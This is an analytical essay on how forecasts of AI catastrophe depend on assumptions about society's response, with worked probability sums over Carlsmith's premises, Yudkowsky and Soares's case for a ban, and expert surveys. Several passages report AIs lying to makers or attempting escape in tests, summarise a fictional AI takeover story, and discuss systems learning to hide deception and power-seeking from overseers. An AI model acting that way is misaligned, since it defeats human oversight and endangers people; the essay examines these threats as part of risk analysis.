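Being nearly certain of catastrophe requires more confidence that society will fail to act than merely thinking catastrophe likely does. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky told the newspaper columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. In 2023 Yudkowsky had called for governments to shut down the development of advanced AI worldwide. Bensinger took him to mean that a shutdown might give a double-digit chance of things going well. If that chance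 is 10%, a 0.5% chance of survival implies at most a 5% chance that governments shut down development, and less if anything else could save people.

Neither figure is a careful estimate, and the 10% is only the lower end of Bensinger's guess about Yudkowsky's view. But on these numbers, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.5% has to be at least 95% sure that governments won't shut AI development down, while someone who puts it at 80% needs no such confidence. Bensinger's defence therefore works well for the claim that catastrophe is likely, but less well for the claim that it is almost certain.

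### Four positions on doom

A commenter on Bensinger's post sorted people's opinions into four positions. The names in the right-hand column are a rough guide to who comes closest to each.

| Position | Who comes closest |
|---|---|
| A. We are almost certainly doomed, whatever we do | Yudkowsky, in the commenter's view |
| B. We might be doomed, but not if we get our act together, which we aren't doing | Ngo in 2021, roughly |
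| C. We might be doomed, but not if we get our act together, and we will | Barnett |
| D. There is nothing to worry about | Nobody in this exchange |

Bensinger replied that he and Yudkowsky believe both A and B. They think we are almost certainly doomed whatever we do, but not if humanity gets its act together "in a massive way". Taken literally, these claims contradict each other. They are consistent if "whatever we do" means anything people are at all likely to do, but then A includes a prediction about how society will act.

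Schubert, who has never said he is confident that people will act, is somewhere between B and C.

Extra effort can be worthwhile under A and C too, although the commenter thought only B justified it. Under A, work that could raise humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 2% would be extremely valuable, and Bensinger defends a desperate effort for roughly this reason. C doesn't mean that people can relax either, because anyone confident that people will solve the problem is usually counting on them to keep working on it.

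### What Yudkowsky and Soares assumed in 2025

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". In 2025, he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding. Because this claim is conditional, someone could accept it and still expect people to survive, if they also expected governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

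Yudkowsky and Soares think governments could stop advanced AI development. *Resources for Chapter 13*, part of the book's online supplement, calls a long global ban the only real path forward. In *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?*, they point out that only a few manufacturers make suitable chips and that most people wouldn't notice if production stopped. Shulman had made much the same argument in 2021. The argument makes the necessary effort sound much smaller than a world war, but Yudkowsky and Soares warn that the opportunity won't last, because other companies are trying to build chip factories.

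Yudkowsky and Soares are less sure that leaders will want a ban. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they call it an open question whether world leaders will accept how little anyone understands AI systems. If leaders do, Yudkowsky and Soares don't think stopping the AI race is unrealistic, although a treaty would need monitoring and strict enforcement. This is much more hopeful than saying governments can't act. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, describes MIRI as betting that the public might be ready to rise up against AI if someone stated the case clearly.

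Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an accident to persuade society to act. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they recall that around 2010 people expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't give a warning, so any visible disaster would probably come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a germ, for example, companies might say that the world needed smarter AI to defend itself.

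They do allow that a disaster could help if officials already had a plan. American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as their opportunity, even though Iraq was largely unrelated to them. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) makes a similar but more hopeful argument that an AI crisis could lead to lasting international rules if governments prepare treaty texts and agree on unacceptable risks beforehand.

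Yudkowsky and Soares's phrase "collective shrug" was a fair description when they wrote it in August 2025. The reaction to the Hugging Face break-in has since been much stronger, though still far from a ban.

### How critics answer

Kraus thinks the book sometimes assumes that society will "sleepwalk into superintelligence". His main evidence is the book's central story, in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. Sable can solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and hundreds of companies adopt it just as uncritically. There is no meaningful regulation. Intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's cyberattacks, and when it starts a plague that lasts for years, nobody suspects an AI.

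Kraus finds this unrealistic now, and even less plausible in a future with AI that powerful. Job losses, scams and attacks would probably have alarmed people by then. He also says that assessing the claim that humanity responds badly to shocks would take a whole book. He adds that measures much milder than a ban could be valuable if alignment turns out to be fairly easy.

Kraus's criticism weakens the story more than the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares could give Sable's makers a safety team and their country a regulator, and still argue that a superintelligence would deceive both. But their argument would then depend entirely on how capable and misaligned the system was, and Kraus thinks neither question is settled. Monitoring by cheaper AI systems, or better security at laboratories, might stop a system that was only slightly superhuman.

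How much governments have to forbid also depends on the technology. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the book barely defends its premise that nobody can soon build superintelligence without giving it the power to pursue long-term goals. If companies could instead build a system that only answered questions honestly, governments could allow that and ban the rest. They would give up much less, and a ban would be easier to agree on.

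Other critics think Yudkowsky and Soares are too optimistic about a ban. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that inspectors can't examine a model as they would a nuclear reactor, and that when one country restricts AI, the work moves elsewhere. Its example is the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Within a year of those limits, the Chinese company SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone, which the limits should have prevented.

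That is a warning about leaks, but it isn't a close test of a treaty, because China was trying to defeat a rival's restrictions. Under a treaty, it would have agreed to the restrictions and could demand that the United States follow them too. Shulman's estimate also allowed for rebuilding, since he thought the world could replace ASML in ten years. A ban that leaked slowly might still give researchers several more years to work on alignment. Whether that would be enough depends on how quickly they can make progress, and Bensinger doubts that even twenty years would be.

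## Does either view build its conclusion into the forecast?

Bensinger and his critics disagree about how hard alignment is and about what people will do, and a single figure such as "20%" mixes the two opinions together. A forecaster can separate them by sorting the possible responses into levels, such as weak, moderate and strong. She multiplies the chance of each level by the chance of catastrophe if that level occurs, and adds up the results:

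*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(weak) × *P*(catastrophe if weak) + *P*(moderate) × *P*(catastrophe if moderate) + *P*(strong) × *P*(catastrophe if strong)

The flood forecast used the same sum with two levels, a levee and no levee. With three levels, the response parameter is three probabilities that add up to 100%.

### When does the prior on society matter most?

Imagine two forecasters who agree completely about the technology. The first is pessimistic about society and gives a weak response an 80% chance, a moderate one 15% and a strong one 5%. The second is optimistic and gives them 20%, 50% and 30%. If the risk of catastrophe is 50% after a weak response, 20% after a moderate one and 5% after a strong one, the pessimist's total is

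0.8 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 43%,

and the optimist's is about 22%. The table repeats the sum for an easier problem and a much harder one.

| Problem | Risk if weak | Risk if moderate | Risk if strong | Pessimist's total | Optimist's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Middling | 50% | 20% | 5% | 43% | 22% |
| Very hard | 95% | 90% | 70% | 93% | 85% |

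Each forecaster holds the same opinion of society in every row, but their totals differ by about 22 points for the middling problem, 8 for the very hard one and less than 1 for the easy one. The difference can't exceed the gap between the risk after a weak response and the risk after a strong one, which is 45 points for the middling problem and 25 for the very hard one. A forecaster's opinion of society therefore matters most when a weak response would probably or quite possibly fail and a strong one would probably succeed.

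Bensinger's argument belongs in the bottom row, which is why he can say that he needs only weak claims about society. Even in that row, the optimist gives humanity a 15% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the pessimist gives it 7%. Someone deciding whether the work is worth doing might care more that the first chance is about twice the second than that they differ by 8 percentage points.

### "Adequate" by definition

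Suppose a forecaster uses only two levels, adequate and inadequate, and calls a response adequate if it prevents the catastrophe. The risk is then 0% after an adequate response and 100% after an inadequate one, so the chance of catastrophe equals the chance of an inadequate response. That is true of every danger, so we learn nothing about AI from it.

A pessimist may confuse two meanings of "inadequate" when arguing that institutions usually respond inadequately to difficult new problems, so AI will probably end in catastrophe. The premise means that institutions usually do less than they should, as regulators did before 2008, but the conclusion follows only if they also do too little to prevent a catastrophe from AI. Many responses are inadequate in the first sense but not the second.

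An optimist who argues that people nearly always respond adequately to dangers they can see can make the same mistake by counting every disaster that didn't happen as an adequate response. Her record will then include dangers that were never serious, possibly much of the Y2K fault among them. Muehlhauser's inference from "elites will take safety measures" to "they will navigate the creation of AI just fine" has a similar weakness if "safety measures" means measures that work.

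To avoid this, the forecaster should describe each level of response so that an observer could tell which one had occurred without knowing the outcome. A weak response might mean only voluntary promises. A moderate one might mean that American and European law required outside testing before release, and a strong one that the United States and China both enforced a limit on training. "A 20% risk after a moderate response" is then a claim that someone could dispute as too low.

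### Where the response enters Carlsmith's estimate

Forecasters can also easily count society's response twice, because people can reduce AI risk at several points. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) divides the risk into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk. His premises concern systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best people at tasks such as research or persuasion.

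| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Where people's response enters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a bearable cost | 65% | Not among his reasons, though a ban would enter here |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Not among his reasons, which concern usefulness and technique |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Regulation, liability and public backlash make unsafe systems less attractive |
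| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | People may respond well to earlier warning shots |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | The world may get "its act together" after the damage |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

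The response affects at least three of these figures, so a forecaster can correctly include it in each of them. A town can build a levee and also keep sandbags ready in case water comes over it, and a forecaster should count both. She double-counts only if she lowers two figures because of an effort that affects just one.

An optimist might do this by counting a law that keeps unsafe systems off the market twice. She halves the 40% for the difficulty of building attractive safe systems, which lowers the total from about 5% to 2.6%. She then halves the chance of trillion-dollar damage for the same reason and gets 1.3%. But the damage figure covers only cases where attractive unsafe systems are still a serious problem, so the law has already failed to do much in those cases. It justifies the second cut only if it also does something else, such as requiring companies to switch off a system that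 misbehaves.

A pessimist might rate alignment as very hard because she expects companies to spend little on it, then raise the chance of damage because these companies don't care about safety. If her estimate of damage already allowed for careless companies, she has counted their carelessness twice. Readers can make the same mistake with Carlsmith's 65% for damage, which already reflects pessimism about international coordination. A reader who raises it because "countries never cooperate" is repeating a reason he used. With Ord's 10%, readers can make the reverse mistake of lowering the figure for optimism it already includes.

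A forecaster can check for double counting by imagining that governments and companies do twice as much as expected, and asking which figures should change. Each change needs its own explanation. If the only explanation for every change is "regulation", the forecaster has probably counted regulation more than once.

The 5% alone doesn't make clear how much society's response affects the total. A pessimist about society who accepts the rest of the estimate but puts the damage premise at 90% and the loss of power at 70% gets a total of about 12%. An optimist who uses 40% and 20% gets about 1.6%, so their views on two premises make an almost eightfold difference. Some of that difference may not be about society, since both premises also depend on how capable the systems are. Carlsmith's own low and high figures for all the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%.

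He also tried a version with only three premises, which again came to about 5%. A single 20% figure in that version includes everything people might do after companies start using the systems. This simplifies the arithmetic but makes it harder to tell what response he assumed.

### The same figure for different reasons

Even with six premises, one number can hide opposite opinions about society. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) turned the six premises into an interactive computer model. One of the people behind the model then held a workshop and reported, in a comment on the paper, that participants found the chance of trillion-dollar damage difficult to estimate because they had to average over very different worlds. In some, people had already built aligned systems and used them for defence. In others, warning shots had led to strong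 responses, or a misaligned system had improved too quickly for anyone to respond.

That averaging is the same sum over response levels, done within a single premise. One forecaster might think a strong response is 70% likely but would prevent the damage only half the time, and that the damage is certain without one. Her probability of damage is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 100% = 65%. Another might also think the damage is certain without a strong response, but that a strong response is only 35% likely and would always work. His probability is also 65%, but if governments do respond strongly, it falls to zero while hers falls only to 50%.

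Someone at the workshop also asked whether spending on defence should count towards the $1 trillion. If it does, a government that spent $1 trillion on protecting people from AI would help make the damage premise true, and a strong response would look like a step towards catastrophe. The participants also suggested splitting the alignment premise, to separate the chance that someone builds a misaligned system from the difficulty of building an aligned one. That would make double counting easier to spot, because a law can change what companies build without making aligned systems any easier to build.

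### Are the response and the difficulty independent?

Forecasters often estimate the difficulty of alignment and the strength of society's response separately, as if neither affected the other. An invented example shows the effect this can have. In it, alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy or hard, and the response is equally likely to be weak or strong. The risk of catastrophe for each combination is as follows.

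| | Weak response | Strong response |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment fairly easy | 20% | 2% |
| Alignment hard | 90% | 40% |

If the difficulty of alignment and the strength of the response are unrelated, the four cases are equally likely and the total risk is 38%. But a hard problem might alarm people, because systems would keep misbehaving in public. If a strong response has an 80% chance when alignment is hard and only a 20% chance when it is fairly easy, the total falls to 33%. A hard problem might instead go unnoticed. If those two probabilities are swapped, the total rises to 43%.

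Assuming independence therefore makes a forecast too pessimistic if hard problems cause alarm, and too optimistic if they stay hidden. The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence that they cause alarm, since people noticed and reacted. Carlsmith gives reasons to expect problems to stay hidden as systems improve. A more capable system can better predict which behaviour people want to see and which attempts to gain power they would catch. Training a system not to lie may only teach it to avoid lies that people would detect. Warning shots could then become rarer without the systems becoming safer, and people might conclude that they had solved the problem.

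A forecast can make a similar mistake by treating the stages of the response as independent. Suppose people have a 50% chance of failing to respond well to warning shots, and a 50% chance of failing again after the first major damage. If the failures are unrelated, both happen 25% of the time. But a government that ignored the warnings may well mishandle the damage too. If half of the possible societies fail 80% of the time at each stage and the other half fail 20% of the time, the average failure rate at each stage is still 50%, but both failures happen 34% of the time, so multiplying 50% by 50% gives too optimistic an estimate.

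Carlsmith warned that people may treat his premises as less related than they are. Each of his figures assumes that the earlier premises are true, but he thought it might be hard to imagine really learning that they were. Pessimists can make the same error in the other direction when they list everything that has to go right, as in the earlier example of ten successes.

The workshop participants thought that dividing the risk as Carlsmith does favours optimism, because humanity survives if any one premise is false. They didn't recommend switching to a list of things that must all go right, which would favour pessimism instead. A forecaster can try both versions and see whether her overall estimate changes. If it does, at least one version leaves out something she believes.

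### Two scenarios from 272 experts

The most recent large survey separates the response from the risk more carefully than most forecasts do. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

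For each of two scenarios, each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no further measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
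|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%.

These figures are much higher than Carlsmith's partly because "catastrophic" means something much milder here. It covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to, for example, democracy. Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, so a loss on that scale would qualify. The experts may also worry more than most, since some of them nominated themselves and each rated only the risks they knew about.

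A pessimist could mistake the 21.5% for what the experts expect to happen, as readers of climate studies did with RCP8.5. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the survey, defines both scenarios. But it makes this mistake a little easier by describing the business-as-usual results as risks "under current trajectories", which a reader could take to include the reforms now under way.

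An optimist could make the opposite mistake and treat the 12% as the prediction, reasoning that governments will obviously take practical, cost-effective measures. This assumes that Yudkowsky is wrong about whether institutions take such measures, which is the point he and his critics dispute. Using the 21.5% instead comes close to assuming that he is right.

A prediction requires the chance of each scenario, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask how feasible the mitigations were, so readers have to supply that chance. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities, someone who gives the mitigations a 20% chance would put the risk from dangerous capabilities at 19.6%, while someone who gives them an 80% chance would put it at 13.9%. Even that large a disagreement about society would change the answer by less than six percentage points.

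These two scenarios aren't the only possibilities. Governments could do much more than the pragmatic scenario assumes, such as by halting development of the most capable systems. Governments and companies could also do less than they did in 2025. Business as usual isn't the worst case, because it assumes that everyone keeps up their existing precautions, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause only a few months after the survey ended. New York's law on frontier AI is a change in the other direction, so neither scenario exactly describes what has happened since.

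The survey has a less obvious problem with double counting. Two of its 24 risks, competitive dynamics and governance failure, are largely failures of society's response. An expert rating competitive dynamics under pragmatic mitigations had to imagine governments and companies making a sensible effort, then estimate the harm from companies racing anyway. An expert can do this, but the answer depends on whether the imagined effort already included slowing the race. The researchers kept their description of the mitigations brief to avoid influencing the answers, and they accept that experts may have pictured different policies.

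### How much of the disagreement is about society?

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts. It suggests that people disagree so widely about AI risk partly because they assume different responses from society without saying so. One study partly supports this explanation.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study from April and May 2023 of 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were forecasters with excellent records on shorter-term questions. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. Among the worried participants, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. Among the sceptics, it rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

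Sceptics and concerned participants disagreed mainly about four things: how soon AI would become powerful enough, how often it would develop goals that led it to kill everyone, how hard killing everyone would be, and whether society would respond adequately. On the last, sceptics expected companies to add safeguards and governments to regulate, and one compared humanity to an immune system that reacts when something goes wrong. Concerned participants replied that efforts on nuclear weapons and climate change had fallen short, and that regulation usually comes after an accident.

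Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the growing reaction to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. One halved a 60% estimate, partly because a slowdown had become more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, and said, "I did not really include this as part of my original model." This is probably the clearest case of someone leaving society's response out of a forecast of AI risk, but it is a small correction from one person, and some of what encouraged the group in 2023 has since reversed.

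One sceptic said his forecast of the risk was low partly because people working on AI safety had high forecasts and would therefore act. Rosenberg and colleagues call this the "warning paradox". By this reasoning, the two sides' forecasts differ partly because one side is giving a warning and the other a prediction, so each may be right about the question it is answering.

But different expectations about society's response can't explain most of the gap. If a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and the chance of a weak response at 10%, she can't put the risk after a weak response above 1.2%. To agree with someone who puts that risk at 50%, she would have to give a weak response at most a 0.24% chance. Hardly anybody is that confident in governments, so the sceptics must also have thought that catastrophe was unlikely even if people responded badly.

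A conversation between two participants, under the aliases Wesley and Blake, supports this. Wesley, who was concerned, thought humanity would probably be fine if researchers solved two technical problems in alignment, and had about an even chance if they didn't. Blake put the risk at about one in a thousand. When Wesley asked about current safeguards, Blake said they didn't seem sufficient, and guessed that future ones would be "haphazard and partially effective". He recognised that this might seem inconsistent with his forecast. His optimism had another source, perhaps a general expectation that the world changes slowly and that particular stories about how it will change rarely come true.

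The study also defined catastrophe very narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A future in which AI ruled over a large human population would not count. Disagreement about that sort of future might depend more on people's views about society and less on how hard they think it is to kill everyone.

### What conditional forecasts leave open

If forecasters gave a separate risk estimate for each level of response, readers could see whether two forecasters disagreed about the technology or about how society will respond. Officials would also learn how much their own actions might reduce the risk. As with the levee, a conditional forecast doesn't become wrong because people act on it.

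Comparing the risk after strong and weak responses can understate how much a strong response helps, because a strong response is also evidence about the danger. In the invented example where a hard problem causes alarm, responding strongly cuts the risk from 90% to 40% if alignment is hard, and from 20% to 2% if it is fairly easy. A government that would respond strongly in either case would face a risk of 21%, compared with 55% if it would respond weakly in either case. But most strong responses in this example happen in worlds where alignment is hard, so the risk given a strong response is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 2% = 32%, only slightly lower than the risk given a weak one, which is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%.

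Forecasters seem to disagree about which of these questions they are answering. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their estimates would change if public concern about AI reached a certain level. Seven of the 11 sceptics said they would become more worried, presumably because they would take the concern as a sign of real danger, and only one said they would become less worried. Of the five concerned participants who answered, three would become less worried and two more worried. Answers about regulation were more consistent. All 11 concerned participants and six of the sceptics said that a "yes" on the study's main regulation question would lower their estimates, and the other five sceptics said it would not change theirs. Few participants in either group would have changed their estimates based on a narrower question about required testing.

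It therefore helps to ask what the risk would be if governments adopted a specific policy regardless of how alarming AI looked, first assuming that alignment is easy and then assuming that it is hard. This also requires the forecaster to state the policy. The drawback is that there are more questions to answer, and experts who already struggle to give one estimate may not be able to give several good ones.

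Forecasters must still estimate how likely each response is, and better models of AI won't give them that estimate. A comment on *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* compares the problem to forecasting Covid-19, where researchers could calculate how infections spread but had much less reliable methods for predicting how the public would behave. For political questions, the commenter suggests war games and the judgement of experts or skilled forecasters. Either bias could affect both methods, so a pessimist and an optimist could start from the same conditional forecasts and still reach very different overall estimates.

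These chances are at least easier to check than the risks they multiply. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance that the United States will require outside testing of frontier models by the end of 2028 will find out within a few years whether it did. Forecasters who keep underestimating or overestimating society's response, such as how many new laws pass, can change the 80% or the 20% without settling how hard alignment is.
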